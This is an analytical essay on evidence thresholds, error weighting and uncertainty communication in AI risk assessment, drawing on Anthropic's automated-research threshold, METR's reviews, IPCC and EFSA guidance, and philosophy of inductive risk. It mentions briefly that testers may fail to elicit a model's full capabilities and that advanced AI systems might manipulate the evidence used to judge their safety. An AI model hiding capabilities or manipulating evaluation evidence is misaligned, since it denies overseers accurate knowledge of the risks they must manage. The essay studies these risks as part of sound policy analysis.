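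Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a serious risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for uncertainty, such as the chance that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. This guards against missed risks, so the code indicates which error to avoid, much as the US Environmental Protection Agency does with its default assumptions, but it doesn't set the size of the margin. If a developer sets its limit at a score of 60% on a test of hacking ability and adds precautions at 50%, readers can't tell whether the ten points reflect an inaccurate test or a strong aversion to missing a risk.

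European law also restricts how much testing a regulator can demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that a required test must be suitable and necessary, and that its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. They suggest starting with the least demanding tests and moving on to others only if the results are worrying or inconclusive. In one of their examples, the first test gives the model the specific code containing a security flaw and asks it to exploit the flaw. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. If a model capable of real attacks would fail this test 1% of the time and an incapable one 80%, a single failure divides the odds that the model is capable by 80.

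Under this proposal, testing continues until the evaluators have "sufficient confidence" in their estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues give no figure for sufficient confidence and say that balancing a test's value against its burden requires a normative judgement. They would also consider the burden relative to the company's size and capacity. A small company might therefore be allowed to provide weaker evidence than a large one about an equally dangerous model. This may be fair to the company, but it makes a missed risk more likely, and a regulator that allowed it should say so.

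*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. For each item, a developer's report earns one point, half a point or none, depending on how well it describes the test. A report could therefore score highly even if the test was far too small for a reader with *L* at 100. STREAM sets no evidence threshold or error weighting for judging the model itself. It is meant to make reports clearer, and readers need clear reports to apply any threshold.

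*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from the spring of 2025 with the checklist and found many places where developers could make their results easier to understand. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires at least those two numbers.

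### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's attempts to judge whether AI is speeding up its own research show how much can depend on an unstated evidence threshold. If AI does most of the work of improving AI, dangerous abilities of every kind may arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its current models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

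METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate research completely, a possibility Anthropic had overlooked. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report.

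Other evidence changed its mind, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. That lack of reports is somewhat like a test that found no problem, and how much it should shift the odds depends on how likely outsiders would have been to find out about such automation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect in July and sets a threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the previous rate. In the second case, the automation of research must also be a plausible reason for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Doubling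 the rate means making two years' normal progress in one, so if progress normally multiplies a measure of AI capability by 9 in a year, it would have to multiply it by 81.

The doubling is a size threshold, like the smallest effect that matters to a medical reviewer. Anthropic does not specify how sure it must be that progress has doubled. It is clearer about the cause, requiring only that automation be a "plausible" explanation. If it required proof, it would have to rule out extra staff and computing power before raising the alarm. This lower standard reduces the chance of missing a real speed-up, though Anthropic doesn't give that as its reason or say how much worse a missed speed-up would be than a false alarm.

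The policy is equally vague about claims of safety, recommending a higher standard of evidence for some models without defining either standard. Anthropic says developers should make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophes significantly more likely. For models that can automate research, it recommends "very high evidentiary standards", because AI systems might by then be able to manipulate the evidence.

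In August, Anthropic published another risk report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models already scored close to the maximum. On a saturated test, two models may get the same score even if one could speed up research far more than the other, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

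In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR saw. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

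METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

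So the two organisations disagreed less about the facts than their statements suggest. If both put the probability of a doubling by July at 40%, the break-even loss ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and anyone who thinks a missed doubling is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm should treat the threshold as met. A higher ratio seems reasonable for an early warning. When Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and test its models systematically for bad behaviour. Those measures cost money and staff time, but most would be useful even if research had sped up by only 1.9 times. Missing a real doubling could leave the company without them when it most needed them.

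### Meeting the threshold on expectation

By autumn the evidence for a doubling was stronger. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the evaluators judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. An analysis based on benchmark scores gave about 1.9, but the result could range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on one assumption about task difficulty. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase in October to AI but called this figure subjective.

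In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra is a METR researcher, but she was giving her own opinion and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Her conclusion is reasonable if a best estimate of about two is enough, but METR's range is much too wide if Anthropic has to be 90% sure that the factor is at least two.

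Anthropic, by contrast, announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. As Zinner reports, it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its general pace of progress, not on how its current models had performed. The announcement appeared in a revised prospectus for its planned sale of shares. In the 2 November version, Anthropic had admitted that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 9 November, it had stated in a technical report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. That statement is compatible with the announcement, because the report concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

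It makes sense for an early warning to count expectations about future models as evidence. Benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for a clear trend would always act late. Counting expectations makes the company less likely to miss an acceleration but more likely to raise a false alarm, since the models may fall short of them.

However, "expect" needs a stated evidence threshold as much as "observe" does. Anthropic could say it expects a doubling whether it considers one 51% likely or 95% likely. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not state which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The choice of document may also have mattered, because investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus. That gives the company a reason to disclose a risk there on weaker evidence than in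 a safety report. Nothing shows that Anthropic applied different thresholds to the two documents, but outsiders can't rule it out while both thresholds remain unstated.

Readers can't check the evidence either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. There may be good reason to keep those forecasts secret, but Anthropic could still publish its evidence threshold, because a sentence such as "We consider this threshold met when we think a doubling within the next year is at least 30% likely" would not help a competitor train anything. METR could then compare the confidential forecasts with that figure and tell the public whether they had reached it.

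## Would reporting only probabilities remove the value judgement?

A panel could avoid choosing an evidence threshold by reporting only probabilities, not findings. For example, it could tell ministers there is a 60% chance that AI agents have raised the rate of successful cyberattacks, and ministers would then decide whether 60% is high enough to act on. If this approach works, the panel has no threshold or error weighting to declare.

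### One forecast for two growers

Weather forecasters already work like this. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of frost tonight at 30%. An apricot grower whose trees are in blossom thinks leaving them uncovered in a frost is nine times as bad as covering them needlessly, so she covers them whenever the chance is above 10%. A cabbage grower thinks the two errors are equally bad, so he covers his crop only when the chance is above 50%. In the table, needless covering counts as a loss of 1 for each grower.

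| Forecast | Apricot grower's expected loss | Cabbage grower's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Frost" | covers: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | covers: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 1.4 |
| "No frost" | does not cover: 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 | does not cover: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 3.0 |
| "30% chance of frost" | covers: 0.7 | does not cover: 0.3 | 1.0 |

Given the probability, each grower makes the better choice for their own crop, and the forecaster doesn't need to know what anyone grows. Either plain forecast leaves one grower worse off.

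Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, made the same point with a batch of polio vaccine. A physician about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey both want to know whether the batch is free of active virus. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. Accepting the hypothesis for both uses would then be wrong for the physician, and rejecting it for both by the physician's stricter standard would be wrong for the vet. The problem is worse for scientific laws, because people rely on them in so many different decisions. Jeffrey concluded that it is not scientists' business to accept a hypothesis for all purposes. They could instead give everyone the same probability, or decide separately for each use.

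Harvard and Winsberg (2022) point out in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation* that Richard Jeffrey stopped short of claiming to have shown that science can be free of values, though some philosophers read him that way. He listed "great difficulties" with his proposal. It required a satisfactory theory of how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, and would be hard to apply even with one. It also did not fit the practice of physics textbooks, which print Maxwell's equations as laws with no probability attached. He allowed that these difficulties might be fatal, but denied that they would rescue Rudner's view that scientists accept hypotheses.

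Still, reporting only probabilities would spare AI panels some arguments. The four dissenters on the invented jobs panel accepted its 60% estimate, so the panel would have had nothing to vote on if it had published only that number.

### Saying only what is beyond doubt

When a panel can't defend any number, Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal*, it can weaken its claims until the evidence puts them beyond reasonable doubt. Scientists can give a range, say only that something is possible, or make a result conditional ("if there is no safe dose, then ..."). His benchmark for "beyond reasonable doubt" is facts that policymakers already take for granted, such as that coal burns and plutonium is toxic. His imaginary "frank scientist" tells ministers which consequences of a policy are possible and which she can rule out. She admits she can't say how likely the rest are, and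 leaves the ministers to decide how cautious to be.

Betz's model is the guidance that the UN's climate panel gave its authors in 2010, under which they make each statement as precise as their knowledge allows. If they can justify a full probability distribution, they report one. If they know only whether a quantity will rise or fall, they report that, and if they know hardly anything, they say so.

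Betz still relies on an evidence threshold, "beyond reasonable doubt", but he sets it so high that how people weigh the two errors hardly matters. If a statement is 99.9% likely to be true, only someone who thinks that making a false statement is more than 999 times as bad as omitting a true one would want the panel to withhold it.

A claim can be certain but useless. "It is possible that AI agents have raised the rate of successful cyberattacks" is beyond doubt, but a minister would learn nothing from it. A panel also has to choose which possibilities to mention, and that choice can make readers more or less afraid even if every sentence in the report is beyond doubt. The UN's AI panel came close to following Betz's recipe when it declined to give a likelihood for human extinction, but its critics still thought the framing served to justify concern.

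The philosopher Stephen John replied to Betz in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that even the climate panel must "translate" its claims. The panel has since conceded something similar. Its 2021 report, quoted in Majszak (2025), describes social values as "implicit in many choices" people make in constructing, assessing and communicating climate information.

Henschen notes in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* that many theorists think value judgements do enter into the testing of hypotheses, and that the dispute is over whether they must. If they are unavoidable, some kind of declaration by an AI panel will always have a purpose, but if they are not, better methods might keep them out and leave the panel with nothing to declare.

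### Is a probability itself a finding?

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 30% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 30%. She must then decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough, which also requires a value judgement.

Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. A forecaster who is unsure of her evidence can include that doubt in her probability. Suppose she is 90% confident that her temperature sensor works. She puts the chance of frost at 32% if it works and 12% if it doesn't. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 32% + 0.1 × 12%, or 30%, and she can calculate it without accepting that the sensor works.

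MacGillivray (2019) points out in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* that the same method can account for doubts about the probability itself. But the single number doesn't show how much new evidence could change it. If an engineer is going to check the sensor at nine o'clock, the forecast will soon change to 32% or 12%, and a grower who could wait until nine would want to know that. MacGillivray suggests that assessors also report how far they expect new data to move their probabilities.

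Steele tries to complete Rudner's argument by distinguishing private from public decisions. Harvard and Winsberg draw a similar line between having a probability and reporting one. A forecaster chooses what to announce, even if she doesn't choose what she believes. If she fears the loss of the apricot crop, she might announce 60% when she believes 30%, and the cabbage grower would cover his crop unnecessarily.

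A forecaster could just report the probability she believes. So Rudner's reply shows that reporting a probability can do harm, but not that her values must raise or lower it. The reply is stronger for those who think the evidence makes exactly one probability correct, because an honest forecaster could still report the wrong one. According to Harvard and Winsberg, she could avoid that risk only if there were a single correct logic of probability and she always applied it correctly.

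Douglas has a better version of the reply. Somebody must judge that any remaining error in the estimate is too small to matter, and she argues that this is always a moral judgement. A forecaster could always run one more simulation, but the growers need to know before dark. The forecaster has to stop at some point, and when she should stop depends on how much the growers would lose from a late forecast and how much from a poor one. But that decision affects how good her estimate is, and gives her no reason to prefer a high number to a low one.

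### Fitting a belief to a scale

Steele's other argument is that scientific advisers usually have to report on a scale that is coarser than their beliefs. Some of the errors they may make in converting their beliefs to that scale can be worse than others.

Suppose a weather service allows its forecasters to describe the chance of frost only as "low" (under a third), "medium" or "high" (over two thirds). One forecaster thinks the chance is between 25% and 40%, which spans two categories, so her belief doesn't determine which word to use. If she says "low", some growers will leave their crops exposed, and if she says "medium", others will cover theirs needlessly. If a rule required her to use the midpoint, 32.5%, she would say "low", but the people who wrote the rule would have made the decision for her by treating the two errors as equally bad.

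Steele is right that some value judgement of this kind is unavoidable, because no scale captures everything an expert thinks. But a panel can make its effect very small by printing numbers or ranges instead of a few broad categories. For example, a service that rounds 30.4% down to 30% can mislead only a grower whose own threshold lies between those figures.

### What the model was built to predict

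Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg argued that values enter earlier, in the computer models that climate scientists use to estimate probabilities. A team that cares most about temperature will adjust its model to match temperature records, which may make the model less accurate about rainfall. In later work, which Harvard and Winsberg summarise, Winsberg argued that such priorities affect estimates of uncertainty in ways that nobody can fully track or correct for. The effects are hidden in the "nooks and crannies" of a model, and other teams then build its estimates into their own models.

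Suppose one team built its weather model for farmers and adjusted it to get night-time temperatures right, while another built its model for airports and concentrated on wind and fog. The first model gives a 33% chance of frost tonight and the second gives 27%. Neither team wanted a particular answer, but each model's purpose affected its estimate.

The philosopher Wendy Parker replied that arguments like this exaggerate the influence of social values. Dressel reports in *Inductive risk* that she pointed out how much a scientist would have to know to justify assigning a probability of 0.38 rather than 0.37 or 0.39. An honest forecaster might say "25% to 35%", which covers both models' estimates, so her choice of model would make no difference.

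Parker's reply works when the models roughly agree. The apricot grower covers her trees at either 27% or 33%, and the cabbage grower does nothing at either. If the airport model had given 60%, a range covering both models would run from 33% to 60%, and the cabbage grower would not know what to do. The forecaster could narrow the range by dropping one model, but her choice of model would again affect what the cabbage grower does.

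Biddle and Winsberg describe a problem that tends to arise in large models with long histories, but they don't show that it must. A forecaster with good records could simply count past cases. If frost followed 9 of the last 30 evenings like this one, she could report a 30% chance without adjusting any model. AI panels usually have only short records of real harm and often depend on tests that other people designed for other purposes, so they should expect the problem.

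### Choosing what to represent

A forecaster who counts evenings "like this one" has to decide which evenings are alike. Harvard and Winsberg think such choices carry their own risk. They say a model should be judged adequate or inadequate for a purpose, rather than true or false, and that modellers sometimes do best with a number they know to be false. For example, a climate model that leaves out the centrifugal effect of the Earth's rotation might compensate by varying the strength of gravity between the equator and the poles. Other quantities have no single true value, such as the speed at which ice crystals fall through clouds, which differs from crystal to crystal.

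They call the danger of choosing badly "representational risk" and use "inductive risk" only for the danger of endorsing a false claim. One of their examples is the choice of a comparison drug in a clinical trial. Researchers who compare adalimumab with methotrexate, two treatments for arthritis, may get an accurate result, but it won't help a patient who has to choose between adalimumab and sulfasalazine.

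Defining "frost" requires a similar choice. On a clear, still night the ground gets colder than the air above it, so the chance of frost might be 30% at the level of the apricot blossom and 55% at the level of the cabbages. Both figures could be correct, but if the service publishes only the 30% figure, the cabbage grower will leave his crop uncovered when he ought to protect it. Evidence about the weather can't settle which figure to publish, because that depends on whose crops the service most wants to protect.

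This reply shows most clearly that values must enter. A panel cannot report on everything, and it cannot decide what is worth reporting from evidence alone. Defenders of value-free science would answer, as they did in Rudner's day, that choosing a question comes before the science starts. Harvard and Winsberg respond that nobody can say exactly where these preliminary choices end, because researchers keep choosing categories, data and parameters throughout their work.

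A minister could make some of these choices for the panel, so the values don't have to be the scientists' own. But she could hardly make them all in advance. For example, she probably won't have considered which break-ins count as AI-assisted before the panel has to decide, and the answer could change the panel's probability estimate a lot.

### The dispute among risk assessors

In the journal *Risk Analysis*, MacGillivray took up the argument on behalf of professional risk assessors. He calls it "ludicrous" to suppose that all of risk management could be free of values, since people need values to decide which risks to study and which harms count. But he wants to keep values out of the core of an assessment, where assessors weigh evidence, estimate quantities and choose models. He thinks they belong in a separate decision analysis, in which officials list their options, estimate the consequences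 of each, state how much they care about those consequences, and rank the options.

One of his reasons is that assessors no longer spend most of their time deciding whether a risk exists. The Delaney Clause, an American food law, treated any additive as unsafe if it caused cancer in people or animals. That became unworkable once chemists found that food contained far more carcinogens than expected, some much more potent than others. Regulators now mostly ask how large a risk is, and an assessor can give an estimate without accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

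For his other main reason, he updates Jeffrey's vaccine example. Overestimating the risk of a flood is a serious mistake if the government responds by moving a town, but a minor one if it responds by improving the evacuation plan. An assessor who wanted to allow for the consequences of error would need a different estimate for every possible response. Officials may also use an assessment years later for a decision that its writers never imagined. MacGillivray would have assessors run several models, vary their assumptions and report the whole spread of results.

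Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that there is no formula for deciding which models to run, how many are enough or which data to trust. Suppose five models put the chance of frost at 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 70%. Their average is 36%. If the forecaster drops the last model because he thinks it is unsound, the average falls to 27.5% and the top of the range falls from 70% to 35%. A grower with a threshold of 30% would cover his crop based on the first average but not the second.

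They also find a tension in MacGillivray's demand that predictions be both informative and reliable. An assessor who hedges more to avoid errors will tell readers less, so somebody has to decide how to balance the two. MacGillivray had already conceded that assessors can rarely capture every source of uncertainty formally, and that trying to do so takes time and money.

MacGillivray is more convincing about the final step. A forecaster who can report a 30% chance of frost has no good reason to apply her own error weighting and just say "frost". Hicks and colleagues are more convincing about the earlier steps, but they treat two claims as one. They write that analysts who make a trade-off are always appealing to a set of values "or at least aligning themselves with" one. But an analyst's choice can align with a set of values she never consulted. For example, a forecaster might use an old model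 that tends to miss frosts only because her computer can't run the new one. The growers suffer just as much whatever her reason for using the old model, so she should tell them about it either way.

### A perfect scientist

Dressel doubts that inductive risk refutes value-freedom altogether. He imagines a scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the progress of science first. To choose a method, she compares the expected benefits of using it with those of not using it. She can give the benefits to science any weight up to 100%. At 100% she ignores every other consequence and still reaches a decision, so she does not have to use moral or political values.

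One could object that ignoring the consequences is also a moral position. Dressel accepts that anyone who ignores them presupposes that doing so is permissible, but he thinks this only means that value-free choices are allowed. He adds that ignoring a harm differs from setting out to cause it. For example, a funding agency may ignore how a rejection affects an applicant's career, but it may not reject people in order to damage their careers.

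Even so, Dressel thinks a perfect scientist *should* sometimes use such values. Suppose two forecasting models are equally good for science, but one errs by missing frosts and the other by raising false alarms. Betz observes that a scientist could choose between them by rolling a die, and that it isn't obvious what value judgement she would then be making. Dressel replies that rolling a die would give up a benefit she could get without making the science worse. If missed frosts do more damage, she should pick the model that raises false alarms. But if one model is clearly better science, a perfect scientist uses it regardless of which errors do more damage.

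Dressel expects near-ties to be common, particularly in young fields and wherever scientists can justify only a range of probabilities. This complicates Parker's point. If the evidence is too weak to distinguish 27% from 33%, the choice of model may not change the range that a forecaster reports. But the same weakness makes it harder to say which model is better, which leaves more room for values in choosing between them.

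Dressel's conclusion is a fair limit on what inductive risk can prove by itself. It doesn't help an AI panel much, because AI is a young field with weak evidence, where near-ties should be common. He also assumes that the general aims of the science are settled before his perfect scientist starts work, but the values that Harvard and Winsberg describe enter when those aims are set.

### What the panel would still have to declare

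Reporting only probabilities would make a declaration shorter. If the jobs panel had published only its 60% probability, it could have left out its evidence threshold, its error weighting and four members' dissent from that weighting. Each reader would then have used her own threshold.

The panel would still have to state its hypothesis precisely. It should also explain what any range allows for and name the studies or models it left out. Scientists already publish much of this when they describe their methods, but they often omit the direction of the likely error. A panel that excluded small studies, for example, could add, "This makes us more likely to miss a recent fall in employment than to report one that did not happen."

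Even with such statements, a reader can easily substitute her own evidence threshold for the panel's, but not her own model, because, as Dressel points out, outsiders usually have only a rough idea of what a different model would have shown. The panel should therefore run the other model too where it can, and print both results.

A panel that reports only probabilities will probably still need an evidence threshold to decide what to include in its summary. Suppose it assigns probabilities to 200 hypotheses and has room for 20 in the summary. If it picks the 20 most probable, it may leave out a catastrophe that it considers 5% likely, and a minister who reads only the summary will not learn of it. The panel could avoid this by publishing a rule such as "The summary includes every catastrophic harm that we consider at least 1% likely, and other harms only if we consider them more likely than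 not."

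## Can AI panels produce probabilities that readers can use?

Reporting only probabilities works if a panel can estimate them and its readers understand them. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) already give probabilities for many of their conclusions. Both have rules for cases where the evidence is too weak to support a probability.

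### The climate panel's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave the climate panel's authors separate scales for likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%, with matching terms for improbable outcomes.

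Confidence is how well founded a finding is. Authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but only the first has good grounds for high confidence in that figure. Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the numbers that earlier guidance had attached to the confidence levels and warned against reading confidence as a probability.

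If authors give a likelihood without a confidence rating, readers can assume that confidence is high or very high. Where the evidence is weaker, authors often give only the confidence rating. An AI panel that followed these rules might write "AI agents raise the rate of successful cyberattacks (medium confidence)". A minister who acts on any claim that is more likely than not to be true could not tell from that sentence whether to act. She would get probabilities mainly for the questions that scientists understand best, and there may be few such questions in AI.

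Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell the climate panel's writers to be aware that they can construct a finding to minimise either false positives or false negatives. Suppose a panel has estimated next year's losses from AI-assisted attacks. It might use the same estimate to write "Losses will very likely exceed £1 billion" or "There is a 10% chance that losses will exceed £20 billion". Both statements could be correct, but the first suits a panel that mainly fears a false alarm, while the second suits one that mainly fears missing a risk.

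Authors must explain how they judged the evidence for each key finding, though they do not have to say which error they had in mind. The explanation may include the "standards of evidence applied", so a chapter could state its evidence threshold without breaking the panel's rules. The guidance also reserves findings of low or very low confidence for "areas of major concern", which in effect sets a lower threshold for more serious matters.

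Authors have sometimes found the scales hard to use. When *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three of the panel's special reports, was published, the panel had not updated its framework since 2010, although critics had complained that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. The panel is now drafting its seventh assessment and invited experts to review the first draft of the physical science part between 10 August and 2 October (IPCC, 2026).

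The climate panel calculates its likelihoods using both Bayesian statistics, which is meant to give the probability that a claim is true given the evidence, and frequentist statistics, which describes how a method would perform over many repetitions. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, concludes that the panel's likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to some method of scoring it. That makes them hard to compare with an evidence threshold, because the formula 1/(1 + *L*) applies to the probability that a claim is true given the evidence. An AI panel could avoid this problem by telling its authors to report how probable they think each claim is, whatever statistics they started from.

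### How readers interpret the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the climate panel intends. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability its authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also consult the panel's table of definitions. A third group saw the panel's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

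When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the panel's intended range, compared with 41% when numbers appeared beside the words. Readers tended to interpret the terms as closer to the middle of the scale than the panel intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The median estimate for "very unlikely", which should mean under 10%, was 33% without numbers and 17% with them. Awkward wording may explain part of this, since three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained the word "not".

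A much larger experiment, reported in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), had similar results. Budescu and his colleagues collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. They randomly assigned people to read eight sentences with either the IPCC's table of definitions or a range beside each term.

| Term | Intended meaning | Estimates within that range, table only | Estimates within that range, numbers beside the term |
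|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | over 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 19% | 37% |

Adding numbers to the terms raised the overall share of readers who interpreted them as intended from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news report on the 24-country study. Numbers helped most with the extreme terms. Yet even with the wording "very likely (greater than 90%)", 63% of readers' estimates were outside that range. Misreading the number is unlikely to explain all of these estimates. Some readers may have given their own opinion about the climate instead of the panel's, and clearer wording would not change that.

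Budescu also recommends redefining the terms to match ordinary usage. He and other colleagues based new boundaries on what American participants meant by the words in daily life, then tested them on the Australian and British responses. About 40% of the estimates fit the new definitions, compared with 26% that fit the climate panel's.

Misreadings like these could cause either error in AI policy. Suppose a panel calls a severe loss of control "very unlikely", meaning 2%, and a minister takes it to mean 33%. If her threshold for acting is 10%, she will act, though she would not have done so at 2%. If the panel calls a rise in cyberattacks "very likely", meaning 95%, and she takes it to mean 86%, she will fail to act if her threshold is 90%. Ministers have advisers and may read more carefully than the volunteers did, but printing the number takes the panel almost no effort.

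### EFSA's rules

Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, adapted the climate panel's scale for EFSA and told assessors always to put the probability range in brackets after each verbal term. They also removed the overlaps in the panel's scale, where an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely".

| Climate panel's term | Climate panel's range | EFSA's term | EFSA's range |
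|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Extremely likely; very likely | 95–99%; 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely; extremely unlikely | 5–10%; 1–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost impossible | 0–1% |

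The rule would have helped in the glyphosate dispute. In 2015 EFSA concluded that the weedkiller was "unlikely" to pose a cancer hazard. On the scale it adopted later, "unlikely" means a probability of 10% to 33%, which many people would find alarming for something sprayed on food. EFSA may well have meant a much lower figure, but readers could not tell.

Under EFSA's method, assessors who feel very uncertain can start with the whole probability scale, from 0% to 100%, and remove any range they do not find credible. If they can't remove any, they report that the assessment is inconclusive. The UN's AI panel came close to reporting this when it declined to estimate the likelihood of human extinction. Had it followed EFSA's method, it would first have asked whether it could at least rule out the highest probabilities.

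In the scientific opinion that accompanies the guidance, EFSA tells assessors to avoid undefined words such as "negligible" and "concern". These words combine judgements about how probable a harm is and whether that probability is acceptable, and only the first is the assessors' job. Assessors who can't estimate a probability must say that it is unknown, and must not hint at one with words such as "unlikely". An AI panel following these rules could write that the probability of mass unemployment is "less than 1%", but not that it is "negligible", and governments would decide whether that probability is acceptable.

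Some European laws require a plain yes or no, so EFSA cannot always report a probability. Its assessors may then give an unqualified answer if they have reached "practical certainty", a probability close enough to 0% or 100% for the decision at hand. EFSA makes decision-makers responsible for setting this evidence threshold, since it may depend on the costs and benefits in each case. If they can't choose a level in advance, they can ask for results at several. If the evidence doesn't meet the threshold, the assessors report that they cannot reach a conclusion.

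EFSA's approach therefore still requires a value judgement, but officials make it. EFSA can leave it to them because it knows who they are. In 2021 it held a two-day workshop on degrees of certainty with risk managers from the European Commission and national authorities, according to its *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*. The UN's AI panel advises every government, and they are unlikely to agree on one level of practical certainty. The panel would have to give them probabilities or choose a default threshold itself.

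### Forecasts in the AI Safety Report

For the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues drew on new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute. Bengio writes in his foreword that this work let them present more specific scenarios and forecasts.

One of their questions is how quickly AI will improve by 2030. Their executive summary describes three plausible paths, in which progress slows or levels off, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research. That passage gives no probabilities. A minister deciding how fast to expand a safety institute would want to know whether dramatic acceleration has a 5% or a 50% chance.

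Forecasters could usefully give probabilities on this question, because they will be able to check them against events fairly soon. By October, METR's evaluators had judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anyone who in February had published a probability of such a speed-up could already have compared it with that estimate.

But the forecasters would first have to define "accelerate dramatically". Benford and colleagues consider a question well defined only if assessors can specify a study or procedure that would settle it, at least in principle. "Will the best score on a named index rise by more than 30 points in 2027?" meets this standard, but "Will people lose control of AI?" does not, because two forecasters who both answer 5% may be imagining different events.

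### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Probabilities of catastrophe are harder to defend. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Bengio and colleagues list as contributors, argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a well-tested theory. Nobody can do either for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, with no record of similar events to check it against.

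Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.5% and another puts it at 4% (both figures are invented). If the world had faced 100 similar but independent dangers, about four would have ended in disaster if the second group were right, and probably none or one if the first were. Such a record would be strong evidence of which group was right. Forecasters can build a record on questions about next year, but skill at those may not carry over to questions about 2100.

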